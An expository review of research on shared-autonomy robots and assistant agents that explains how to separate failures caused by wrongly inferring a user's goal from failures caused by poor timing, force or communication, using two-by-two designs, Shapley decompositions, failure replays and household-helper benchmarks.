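# Separating inference errors from interaction-design errors in studies of AI and robot assistants

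## What is the difference between guessing the wrong goal and acting badly on the right one?

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control a machine together. In a typical case, a person steers a robot arm by joystick towards one of two objects on a table while the robot helps. The user rarely states a goal, so the robot estimates it from the joystick movements and adds movements of its own. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace such research back more than 40 years, through space robotics, surgery and aids for people with disabilities. The robot can estimate the wrong goal, or it can estimate the right one and act on it badly. The robot arm shows this difference most plainly, but household robots, self-adjusting menus and language-model agents can fail in the same two ways.

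Suppose a table has a bottle on the left and a box on the right, and the user wants the box. In one trial, the robot arm drifts towards the bottle and the user has to drag it back. In another, the arm heads for the box from the start, but so abruptly that the user pulls against it, and the gripper jerks back and forth before it settles. If both trials take 25 seconds and a smooth reach takes 12, the completion times show that both trials were slow, but not that they went wrong in different ways.

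### From evidence to behaviour

Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, ran an experiment on such a table, with two graspable objects in every trial and the farther one as the user's goal. They split the robot's job into predicting what the user intends and then deciding how to use the prediction, and they consider the second step the far subtler challenge. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, still describe the common approach as these two steps, calling it "predict-and-blend".

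The first stage is goal inference. It takes evidence from the user and produces a probability for each possible goal, usually by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Here P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the latest joystick movement, and P(action | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would make that movement. Dividing by P(action) makes the updated probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

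Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants the box and 0.5 that the user wants the bottle, and the user pushes the joystick to the right. People who want the box make that push 60% of the time, and people who want the bottle make it 20% of the time, perhaps to get around an obstacle. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding rate gives 0.30 for the box and 0.10 for the bottle. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A second, equally informative push to the right raises the probability of the box to 0.90. A push straight ahead, which both kinds of user would make equally often, does not change the probabilities.

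Bayes' rule is easy to apply, but its inputs are hard to get right, so a robot can apply it correctly and still choose the wrong object. Fu and colleagues mention one way to get P(action | goal), which is to compare the direction of the user's push with the direction the robot itself would take towards each goal. A user who swings left around a mug on the way to the box will then look like a user who wants the bottle. The list of goals may also be incomplete. If the user wants a sponge that isn't on it, the probabilities of bottle and box still add up to one, and no amount of evidence can lead to the right answer. Fu and colleagues deal with this by having a language model propose new candidate goals as the scene changes, and by returning full control to the user when the joystick movements fit none of them.

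The second stage is the action rule, which turns the goal estimate into behaviour. The same estimate can lead to different behaviour under different rules. When the estimate for the box is 0.75, one rule might do nothing because its threshold is 0.8, another might already be steering the arm because its threshold is 0.6, and a third might ask the user to confirm the box. In a robot arm, the action rule normally includes arbitration, which sets how much of the motion comes from the user's command and how much from the robot's own plan. The simplest form is a weighted average of the two.

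An action rule can also use more than the most probable goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) makes assistance depend on the whole set of probabilities, but it also trains inference and action towards a single objective, which blurs the boundary between them. Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) observe in *GUIDER* that most shared-autonomy systems tie inference closely to the control policy. Their own system only does the inference. It produces a probability for each object or region the gripper could grasp, which different control schemes can then use. This separation helps researchers study failures, because they can see at any moment which object the robot took to be the goal.

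### The two errors defined

An inference error is a failure caused by the assistant's wrong estimate of the user's goal. An interaction-design error is a failure caused by when, how forcefully or how visibly the assistant acts, or by how it communicates, even though its estimate is right. The estimate counts as right here when the goal with the highest probability is the one the user has. The drift towards the bottle is therefore an inference error, and the lurch towards the box is an interaction-design error. If a gripper finds the box, approaches it gently and drops it because its fingers are slippery, the failure is neither type of error.

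*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into detecting intent, arbitrating control and giving feedback to the user. Here, "interaction design" includes both arbitration and feedback. It covers when the assistant helps, how forcefully it does so, how much control the user keeps, what the assistant displays, and whether and how it asks.

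The abrupt reach for the box is a mistake of timing and force. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats timing as a distinct problem of when to bring in assistance and how to divide control as the task goes on. For force, Dragan and colleagues describe a range from timid to aggressive. A timid robot keeps its share of the motion small even when its confidence in the goal is high, while an aggressive one may take a large share even when its confidence is low. Either can be a mistake. If an arm correctly identifies the box but barely helps, it leaves the tiring work to the user, which is as much an interaction-design error as reaching too abruptly.

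Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* that a human and a machine can come into conflict even when their high-level aims agree. They offer two measures of conflict, each running from 0 to 1. Directional opposition is 0 when both push in the same direction and 1 when they push in opposite directions. Effort mismatch is the difference between the strengths of the two pushes divided by their sum. If the user pushes towards the box with strength 1 and the robot pushes the same way with strength 4, opposition is 0 and mismatch is 3/5, or 0.6. If the robot instead heads for the bottle, pushing just as hard as the user but in the opposite direction, opposition is 1 and mismatch is 0.

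The numbers so far distinguish the two failures, but only until the startled user pulls the joystick back to slow the arm. The user and the robot then push in opposite directions in the box trial too. A recording of their pushes without the robot's goal estimate can therefore make a correct guess look like a wrong one.

No single level of user control is always right. Too little machine autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload, and too much can erode the user's sense of being in control, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field. One option is to let users decide. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot arm with a dial that lets users set the robot's share of control at any point in the task. The dial changes what the robot may do with its information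 about the goal without adding to that information.

An assistant should display its estimate of the user's goal because the user normally cannot see it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, explain that the user of a joystick-driven arm therefore has to guess whether the robot needs correcting. Their alternatives include an on-screen frame around the robot's current estimated target, frames around every candidate with a confidence score for each, and spoken versions of both. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) uses augmented reality to show the robot's goal and planned path in the scene. If a frame had appeared around the box a second before the arm moved, the user might have let the arm continue.

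The remaining option is to ask the user. Among the systems that *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reviews, some request clarification when the goal is uncertain, some propose an action and wait for the user to confirm it, and one hands back control when the user attempts an unfamiliar task. The user's answer improves the goal estimate, but the action rule determines whether and how often to ask. A robot that correctly gives the box a probability of 0.95 but still asks about it every two seconds has inferred the right goal and will annoy the user anyway. Dragan and colleagues give Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, as their example of well-meant assistance gone wrong. It offered help regardless of the situation, and many users found it irritating.

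### Why the difference matters in practice

The two faults need different repairs. If the arm keeps going to the bottle, its inference needs a more realistic model of how people steer around obstacles, a fuller list of goals, or an extra source of evidence such as the user's gaze, which Hagenow and colleagues note is often added to joystick input. If the arm lurches at the box, it needs a different action rule or interface, perhaps with a slower build-up of force, a limit on the robot's share of the motion, or a display.

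Choosing the wrong repair can do harm. In many of these systems, including the one Belsare and colleagues use, the robot's share of control rises with its confidence in the goal. Suppose a team sees slow trials, suspects bad guesses and adds an eye tracker. The robot's estimated probability that the goal is the box now reaches 0.95 instead of 0.75, so the arm pulls harder and sooner. If the problem was the arm's abruptness, better inference has made the robot worse to use. The opposite mistake is milder. Softening an arm that often picks the bottle by mistake makes each wrong guess easier to correct, but it doesn't improve the guesses, and it reduces the help users get when the robot has the goal right.

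The usual measures give such a team little guidance. Hagenow and colleagues, who reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, list the NASA task load index, a workload questionnaire, as the most common, along with success rate, effort, completion time and tracking error. All of these measure the combined result of both stages. Both trials at the table count as successes because the user ends up holding the box, and both took 25 seconds and were hard work. If 30% of a system's trials are slow, the cause may be wrong guesses, clumsy approaches to the right object, or any mixture of the two, so two systems with identical averages may need different repairs.

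Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, and they also come from respondents who saw the arm move but not the estimate behind the movement. Dragan and colleagues asked their participants, among other things, how well the robot's motion matched the motion they had intended. That is a sensible question about the experience, but either the drift to the bottle or the lurch to the box could equally explain a low score. Users may also misidentify the cause, since a sudden movement can easily look like a misunderstanding.

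To separate the causes, experimenters have to control one of the two stages or examine the failures one by one. In a known-goal condition, which papers often call an oracle, they give the assistant the true goal, so any remaining errors cannot come from a wrong estimate of it. In a fixed-inference comparison, they run two versions of an assistant that use the same inference system and differ only in how they act or what they show. Belsare and colleagues do this by changing the display but not the inference or the control. In failure coding, human readers or a model sort the recorded failures by cause after the experiment.

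## How can a shortfall in performance be divided between the two?

A known-goal condition and a fixed-inference comparison each change one stage of the assistant, so crossing them gives a two-by-two design. The assistant either infers the goal or is given it, and it uses either interaction design A or B. Suppose the robot arm lurches under A, while under B it builds up force slowly and gives way when the user pulls against it. The table shows hypothetical success rates for the four combinations, or cells.

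| | Goal inferred | Goal known | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Design B | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Design gap | 20 points | 5 points | |

The inference gap is the success rate with a known goal minus the success rate with an inferred goal, under the same design. The design gap is the success rate of B minus that of A, with the goal either inferred in both cases or known in both. Each gap has two values here, and the interaction term measures how far they differ:

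interaction = (B, known) − (A, known) − (B, inferred) + (A, inferred) = 85 − 80 − 70 + 50 = −15 points

The same figure comes from subtracting one inference gap from the other (15 − 30) or one design gap from the other (5 − 20). If it were zero, the gain from making both repairs would equal the sum of their separate gains.

No estimate of the goal can be more accurate than the truth, but B is only one alternative to A, and a design better than B would make the design gap larger. Interaction-design errors that A and B share may therefore cause some of the failures in the best cell (15% of trials), as may faults such as slippery fingers.

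### Why the order of repairs matters

Success is 35 points higher in the best cell than in the worst. A team that repairs inference first gains 30 points from that repair and 5 from then changing the design. A team that changes the design first gains 20 points from that change and 15 from then repairing inference. The first team would attribute 86% of the shortfall to inference errors and the second 43%, even though both start and finish with the same success rates.

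Economists have the same difficulty when they divide a difference in wealth or wages among its causes. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain among players, which Shorrocks (2013) applied to problems of this kind in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. For the robot arm, it assigns (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points to inference and (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points to design, which add up to 35. Audoly and colleagues work through an equation in which two inputs interact, and each input receives its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The robot arm's interaction is 35 − 30 − 20 = −15 points, so inference again receives 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 and design 20 − 7.5 = 12.5.

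The interaction is negative because a forgiving design lets users correct wrong guesses. Suppose the robot picks the right object in 60 of 100 trials, and that it succeeds in those trials as often as it does when it knows the goal. Under A, 48 of the 60 succeed, so only 2 of the 40 trials with a wrong guess can have succeeded. Under B, 51 of the 60 succeed, which leaves 19 successes among the 40 wrong guesses, because the arm gives way and the user can pull it off the bottle in time. Of the 20 points that B gains, 17 come from trials in which the robot guessed wrong. When the robot knows the goal, there are no wrong guesses to correct, and B gains only 5 points. The inference gap thus depends on how often the robot is wrong and on how often a wrong guess leads to failure, which the design largely determines.

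The averaging is easier to understand trial by trial. For simplicity, this example assumes that each trial would end the same way if repeated under the same conditions, that neither repair ever spoils a success, and that no failure needs both repairs at once. The 50 failures under A with an inferred goal then consist of 15 that only the true goal would prevent, 5 that only design B would prevent, 15 that either would prevent, and 15 that neither would. When the repairs are applied in sequence, the first gets the credit for all 15 failures that either would prevent. The Shapley split gives each repair half of them.

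That is fair but may not be informative. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares a joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so dividing the pleasure between the two makes little sense. It favours reporting the interaction separately, here as 30, 20 and −15. A team with time for one repair needs those separate figures, because repairing inference adds 30 points to an arm with design A and 15 to an arm with design B, and no arm in the table would gain 22.5.

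### What happens when cells are missing

Most studies fill only two or three of the cells, largely for practical reasons. Researchers who want a ceiling for their inference method may have no second design to test, and each extra cell in a study with people means more sessions. Many experiments with robots and household helpers add a known-goal condition to a single assistant, which fills the top row and gives an inference gap of 30. A fixed-inference comparison fills the left column and gives a design gap of 20.

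Even a study with both comparisons does not test design B with an assistant that is given the goal. Adding the two gaps to the starting rate would predict 50 + 30 + 20 = 100% success there, but the true figure in the example is 85%. The three measured success rates are also consistent with a figure of 72%, which might occur if B yielded to every accidental joystick movement. B would then raise success by 20 points when the assistant guesses the goal and lower it by 8 points when the assistant is given it. The averaged design share would still be +6, which would hide the harm. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes this objection to Shapley averaging in economics, where the choice of reference group can reverse the sign of an effect.

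Even with all four cells filled, the answer may be unclear. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains that an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main-effect estimate. With 100 independent trials in each cell of the example, the 95% interval for the averaged inference share would run from about 14 to 31 points. The interval for the interaction would run from about −32 to +2 points, which includes zero, so the experimenters could not rule out that the effects of the two repairs add up.

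Complete designs are more practical with software agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent in 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks. They varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. This interaction is positive, unlike the one with the forgiving arm. The study does not measure an inference gap, because the information concerned how to do the task rather than what the user wanted, but it shows that a complete design can reveal how factors interact.

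*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent and calculates each component's Shapley value directly from the results. On one question-answering benchmark, tool use had a value of +0.177 and planning a value of −0.029, so planning made the agent slightly worse on average. On a mathematics benchmark, the agent with all five components answered 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the best combination of three.

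### Replaying a single failure

The four cells are averages, so they do not show which failures came from wrong guesses. An experimenter can examine a single failure by restoring the episode to an earlier state, giving the assistant the true goal and letting it continue. If it now succeeds, the wrong guess looks like the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that experimenters have to run such a change, because a reader who labels a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

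Replay suits software better than people, since a user who has already struggled with a robot arm will steer it differently the next time. But even software is hard to replay exactly. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded every response that a team of agents received from its models and tools, then replayed those responses up to the point where they wanted to intervene. After that point the outside world could still differ, and in one replay Wikipedia's server refused a request that it had answered in the original run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats deciding which reconstructed episodes are fit for later analysis as a separate problem.

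A bigger problem is that some failed runs would succeed by chance if repeated. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70% of runs, each run is independent, and the experimenter repeats the failed runs without changing anything. Out of 100 episodes, on average 30 fail at first, and 21 of those succeed the second time. An experimenter who supplied the true goal in the second run would therefore seem to have repaired 70% of the failures, even if the goal made no difference.

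How often this happens depends on the failures. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed web tasks from the beginning, up to three times each, and only 6.90% of them succeeded. These were hard tasks that the agents failed consistently. The successes were much less stable. When the researchers reran 54 successful episodes three times each, 39 failed at least once, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, was zero throughout.

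Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found similar instability in whole benchmark scores. They ran coding agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 tasks, repeating each setup ten times. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and zero temperature did not remove the variation. A 5-point gap, like the design gap in the known-goal column, could easily appear between two single runs of the same assistant.

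One remedy is to repeat the replay with and without the change. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether a model could diagnose another agent's failure in a simulated back office. They restored the failed run, replaced one action with the one the diagnosing model proposed, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from its original action, and subtracted that success rate from the first. The best of 13 models scored +51.3 points on 62 failures.

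The same control works for a replay with the true goal. If the assistant succeeds in four of five runs with the goal and three of five without it, knowing the goal has raised success by 20 percentage points rather than 80. With only five runs per condition, a single lucky run also changes the result by 20 points, so the estimate for any one episode is rough. Canale and Soulis reduced the noise by keeping only failures that the placebo repaired at most 20% of the time. Their result therefore applies to systematic failures and leaves out the borderline ones, where chance matters most.

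Another remedy is a paired test that reruns the successes as well as the failures. Rerunning only the failures would miss the episodes that get worse. If giving the true goal to the assistant that succeeds 70% of the time makes no difference, about 21 of 100 episodes should change from failure to success and about 21 from success to failure. With McNemar's test, experimenters look only at the episodes that change and check whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. If 25 episodes improve and 11 get worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time.

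Luan and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare repair methods on the same failures. A single intervention repaired 20.15% of them when made at a suspicious step and 3.73% when made at a random step. They also describe an agent that had failed to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On a rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that it was relying on general historical patterns instead of the data the task required, so the rerun succeeded without repairing the original failure.

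In a simulator, an experimenter can also remove some noise by using the same random draws in both runs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that this is hard with language models because the two runs soon contain different text. Shah also simulated a failure that required two bad steps, so correcting either one would have prevented it, as with the 15 trials at the table that either repair would have saved. Testing the steps one at a time can make each look fully responsible. The Shapley calculation gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

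### Component substitution

Giving an assistant the true goal is a special case of an older technique, in which engineers replace one component's output with the correct output and let the rest of the system run. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied it to a program that captions images. A detector listed the objects and activities in the image, a language model turned the list into candidate captions, and a reranker chose the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component at a time. Workers also judged the final captions, which showed whether the corrections had improved them.

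Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker to 73.6%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. With all three corrections the rate was 86.9%, a gain of 29.1 points, while the separate gains add up to 27.5. These totals are close, but there may be larger interactions that cancel out. The main comparison omits the three combinations in which workers corrected exactly two components, so it does not allow a Shapley split, which requires all eight combinations.

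Better input sometimes made the captions worse. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, to 57.1%. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed. The language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues explain that engineers may tune a later component to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, so correcting the earlier one causes new failures. A known-goal condition carries the same risk. If an action rule has been tuned to uncertain guesses, the arm may lurch when the rule is given a certain goal, and the inference gap will then look smaller than it would with a suitable rule.

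Later researchers combined substitution with Shapley values. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) estimates how much the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of language-model agents each contribute, and finds that reflection contributes little.

### The value of missing information in coding tasks

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used Shapley values for a different purpose. They had a language model rewrite descriptions of software problems from a standard set of coding tasks to hide one to three of six kinds of information, such as error messages, the expected behaviour and the software version. One coding agent, with the same settings throughout, then attempted 700 of the incomplete versions without asking questions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions.

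The researchers fitted three statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated how much each kind contributed to the predictions. Error information contributed most, with a mean value of 0.183, followed by implementation details with 0.098. Expected behaviour, the kind closest to a user's goal, had a value of only 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking.

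The players in the two-by-two design are two repairs to the assistant, whereas the players in the coding study are kinds of information, and that study never changes how the agent acts. The coding study can therefore suggest which missing fact lowers this agent's performance most, but not whether a different interaction design would have worked better without that fact. Its values are average sizes of contributions to a prediction, so they do not add up to the 20.1 points that the agent lost. In the two-by-two design, the repairs' shares of 22.5 and 12.5 points add up to the full 35.

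Vijayvargiya and colleagues then used the values to train a model that asks the user questions before the coding agent starts. With a simulated user answering, the agent solved 36.8% of 250 tasks, compared with 32.0% when the training did not reward questions about the more valuable kinds of information. Here both the assistant's communication and the agent's knowledge of the task changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

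## What happens when a robot or household helper is told the true goal?

A known-goal condition gives a ceiling for goal inference, and a random-goal condition, in which the assistant pursues a goal picked by chance, gives a floor. Suppose a helper completes 80% of tasks with the true goal and 70% with an inferred one. Its inference looks good, unless it also completes 68% with a random goal. A simple score places the inferred goal between the two limits:

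share of the range recovered = (inferred − random) / (known − random)

Here the score is (70 − 68) / (80 − 68), or 17%. A helper could do worse than the floor of 68, since a random goal is sometimes partly right. The floor also differs from the result with no helper, because a helper with the wrong goal can leave the user worse off than working alone.

### One household helper with three kinds of goal

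*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tested all three kinds of goal in simulated apartments. The helper first watches a simulated user, Alice, complete a household task once, and infers her goal. It then joins her in a different apartment, where she has the same goal and they have 250 steps to reach it. A goal consists of two to eight conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The main measures are the success rate and the speedup, which is Alice's time alone divided by her time with the helper, minus one. A speedup of 0 means no time saved, and 1 means the pair took half as long as Alice alone.

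On the main set of 100 tasks, the helper inferred 96% of the conditions in Alice's goal, and 85% of the conditions it inferred were in her goal. Puig and colleagues plot the success rates and speedups for this set without printing the values. They report that the planner did best with the true goal and still helped effectively with the inferred one. With a random goal, it hindered Alice and often undid what she had just done. The random goal conflicted with hers in 40% of all episodes and in 65% of those that involved putting away groceries or setting out a meal.

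A second set of tasks combined two activities, such as washing dishes and putting away groceries. The inference was much worse here, with 68% of inferred conditions correct and 64% of true ones found. The helper saved time on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but it also caused some tasks to fail. Alice succeeded in 95.4% of these episodes alone and in 88.6% with the helper. Puig and colleagues blame the weaker inference for the poorer results on this set. That is plausible, but they report no result for a helper given the true goal on these tasks, so the combined tasks may also have been harder to share.

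In this study's known-goal condition, the planner is given the true goal and also uses Alice's plan to drop whichever part of the goal she is about to work on. The helper with an inferred goal does not do this, so it may walk across the apartment for a plate that Alice is already picking up. That would be an interaction-design error, but the comparison would include it in the inference gap.

Other failures had little to do with the goal. The planners did not account for the exact paths Alice and the helper would walk, so the helper sometimes blocked her way. One helper that had learned all its behaviour by trial and error often picked up the right object but failed to put it in the right place, which is neither an inference error nor an interaction-design error. Even a helper that acted at random sometimes saved Alice time, because it opened cupboards and she could see inside.

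Twelve people then took Alice's place in 90 trials, using 30 of the tasks. They worked with the planner using inferred goals, the same planner using random goals, or a partly learned helper. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated Alice, and people's ratings agreed with the objective scores. But when the helper had a random goal, people succeeded more often than the simulated Alice. In one episode, the helper kept trying to put a wine glass in the dishwasher when it belonged on the dinner table. The simulated Alice fought over the glass endlessly, while a person finished everything else first and then came back for it. The simulation therefore overstated the harm that wrong goals did when the helper worked with people. The human trials did not include a helper with the true goal, so they don't show how well people would have done with one.

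### Why a known goal may not give a true ceiling

In a real home, a helper would rarely see a full demonstration before starting. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so the helper had to infer the goal while the user was already working. Their system, also called NOPA, uses a neural network to propose 20 possible goals. It predicts what the user would do next under each one and discards those that the user's actions contradict. It then scores each useful thing it could do. With the weights used in the study, the score is:

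value = p × (user's steps − helper's steps) − helper's steps − 5 × added disorder

Here p is the share of the remaining goals that call for the action, and the difference in steps counts as zero if the user would be faster. Added disorder is how much further the action would take the home from its original state. Suppose the user would need 40 steps to put a plate on the table, the helper would need 10, and the move adds one unit of disorder. If 15 of 20 goals call for the move, its value is 0.75 × 30 − 10 − 5 = 7.5. If only 5 do, the value is −7.5, and the helper should wait. If the helper knows which object the user needs but not where the object should go, it can hand the object to the user.

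NOPA gave a larger speedup than every other helper that had to infer the goal, including one that acted only on the most probable goal. A helper told the true goal gave a speedup of 1.29, using the same formula as before. At that rate, a task that takes the user 100 steps alone takes about 44 with help.

Puig and colleagues treat 1.29 as an upper bound, but their known-goal helper uses the older planner from the first study. That planner does not choose to hand over objects, though handovers can save time even when the goal is certain. In one episode, NOPA gave an apple to a user who was already standing next to the fridge. NOPA's planner might therefore exceed 1.29 if it had the true goal, but the study did not test this. It compared the old planner with a known goal to the new planner with an inferred one, which is a diagonal comparison in the two-by-two design. In the robot-arm example,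 the same diagonal comparison gives 80 − 70 = 10 points, although the inference gap under design B is 15.

The researchers also ran 40 trials with 10 people, who worked alone, with NOPA, with the helper that used only the most probable goal, or with a helper that had a random goal. The conditions ranked in the same order as with the simulated user, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between human and simulated users. With only 10 episodes to compare, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Again, nobody worked with a helper that knew the true goal.

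A known-goal ceiling can also include advantages other than knowing the goal. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a helper assists simulated people with physical limits, such as a wheelchair user or a child who can't reach high shelves. The known-goal helper follows the same rules as an ordinary one, but it also recognises every object perfectly and knows how far the task has progressed. When the target location was high up, the share of objects delivered was 35% with the ordinary helper and 61% with the known-goal helper. Some of that gain may have come from better object recognition rather than from knowing the goal.

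The study's measure of goal inference, the share of the objects delivered by the helper that the user wanted, has a similar problem. A pure measure of inference would have given the known-goal helper 100%, but it scored only 82% to 91% on the indoor and shopping tasks. The ranking of the helpers also depends on the outcome measured. In a home full of obstacles, a helper based on a language model had a slightly higher efficiency gain than the known-goal helper (0.89 against 0.87), but its team delivered fewer of the objects (42% against 60%).

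### Failures that remain when the goal is right

*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a helper given the true goal, a goal predicted by a neural network, or a random goal. The same search program chose the helper's actions in all three cases. The simulated user worked in a kitchen and had one limitation, such as being unable to lift heavy objects or open a microwave. Each episode lasted at most 30 steps.

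| Measure | True goal | Predicted goal | Random goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 59.3% | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| Individual goals completed | 80.4% | 48.2% | 34.8% |
| Helping rate (help given when needed) | 0.678 | 0.328 | 0.015 |
| Helping necessity (whether the help was needed) | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.015 |
| Average steps | 16.3 | 26.7 | 29.0 |

On task completion, the predicted goals recover (17.8 − 4.3) / (59.3 − 4.3), or 25% of the range. The share may be this low despite the network's 83.6% accuracy because a task such as making breakfast can involve seven goals in sequence. If errors were independent, the network would get all seven right only 29% of the time.

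The search program is also partly to blame. Cao and colleagues also trained a helper that used the network's internal signals instead of a single predicted goal, and it completed 48.3% of tasks. Several things changed at once, because the signals included an estimate of what the user was able to do and the helper had practised in the simulator. Even so, using the same network differently nearly tripled the success rate. The 41.5-point inference gap therefore applies to this search program, not to the network in general.

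The known-goal helper did best on every measure, including helping necessity, where it scored 0.610 and the trained helper scored 0.498. But knowing the goal was not enough for it to know when to hold back. Helping necessity is meant to reflect how much of the help went to things the user could not do alone, so a score of 0.610 would mean that about four in ten of the helper's contributions were unnecessary. The exact meaning is uncertain, because under the paper's formula the score could not exceed the success rate, and here it does.

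In a clearer example, a user is trying to put a potato in the microwave but can't open the door. One version of the trained helper opens the door and later also switches the microwave off, which the user could have done. Another version opens the door and leaves the rest to the user. Both have understood the goal, so the unwanted extra help is an interaction-design error. Training penalized the second version for doing things the user could manage. Both versions used the same fixed prediction network, and the penalty raised helping necessity from 0.455 to 0.498, while task completion barely changed (48.8% against 48.3%). The penalty stands in for the user's discomfort, which Cao and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

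A helper that knows the true goal can still fail for reasons other than interaction design. The helper with the true goal failed in 41% of tasks, and it may have planned badly because its search looked at most five steps ahead. A helper that can't work out how to heat a potato would fail even with no user present. To identify interaction-design errors, experimenters have to look at how the helper's actions affected the user. Du and colleagues found such an error in the home full of obstacles, where helpers based on language models often carried objects by themselves and left the wheelchair user stuck behind furniture.

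### Knowing the options but not the choice

An "oracle" assistant is not always told the user's goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use the term for an assistant that is given the locations of the possible target objects but not told which one the user wants. They compared it with VOSA, a system that finds the objects through a camera on the robot's wrist. Eighteen people steered a real robot arm by joystick with each assistant and without help. Both assistants used the same methods to choose among the objects and to combine the user's commands with their own, so the comparison tests only how they got the objects' locations.

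VOSA did nearly as well as the baseline when the baseline had a correct list. In a task of moving two objects, a non-inferiority test showed that VOSA was within 10.5% of the baseline's completion time, or about 8 seconds, and within 16.3% of its joystick effort. Both assistants significantly reduced effort compared with unaided control.

The researchers then gave the baseline wrong information. In one task the target was behind two other objects, and the baseline's list contained only those two. The baseline was significantly slower than unaided control, and no user preferred it. On a seven-point scale, users rated their frustration at 5.28 with the baseline, 2.11 with VOSA and 1.61 without help. One user complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop".

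The confidence formula helps explain this, because it gives a weight of 0.7 to how close the gripper is to a listed object and only 0.3 to how well the user's command agrees with a movement towards it. If the command and the movement both have a length of 1, a gripper very close to a listed object has a confidence of about 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 when the user pushes towards the object, and still 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when the user pushes directly away. The user could succeed only because the arbitration never gave the robot more than 80% of the control. The missing target caused the inference error, but the action rule determined how hard the user had to work to overcome it. More generally, the two kinds of error are harder to separate when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list.

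An outdated list did much less harm. In one task, a second person kept putting bottles on the table for the user to shelve, so the baseline's list was correct only at the start. VOSA needed 1.7% less time and 7.7% less joystick effort than the baseline, but neither difference was significant. Users still rated VOSA higher for recognising the task (5.88 against 5.05) and for being helpful (6.11 against 5.00).

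Three of the 18 users preferred unaided control in every task, including the one where the baseline had a perfect list. Better information about the goal may do little for people who want to steer the arm themselves.

### Changing the guess and keeping the planner

Researchers can also keep the planner the same and vary the inference. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the planner from NOPA and the same household benchmark to compare language models as the source of the goal estimates. They also trained small models by rewarding them for proposing goals that made the user's observed actions likely, so the training did not need examples labelled with the true goal.

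With random goals, the planner made the user 2.2% slower. With goals estimated by a model with 4 billion parameters, the user was 2.3% faster before the model was trained and 19.1% faster afterward. The speedup was 9.4% with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash, both run without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. The planner was the same throughout, so these differences come from the goal estimates.

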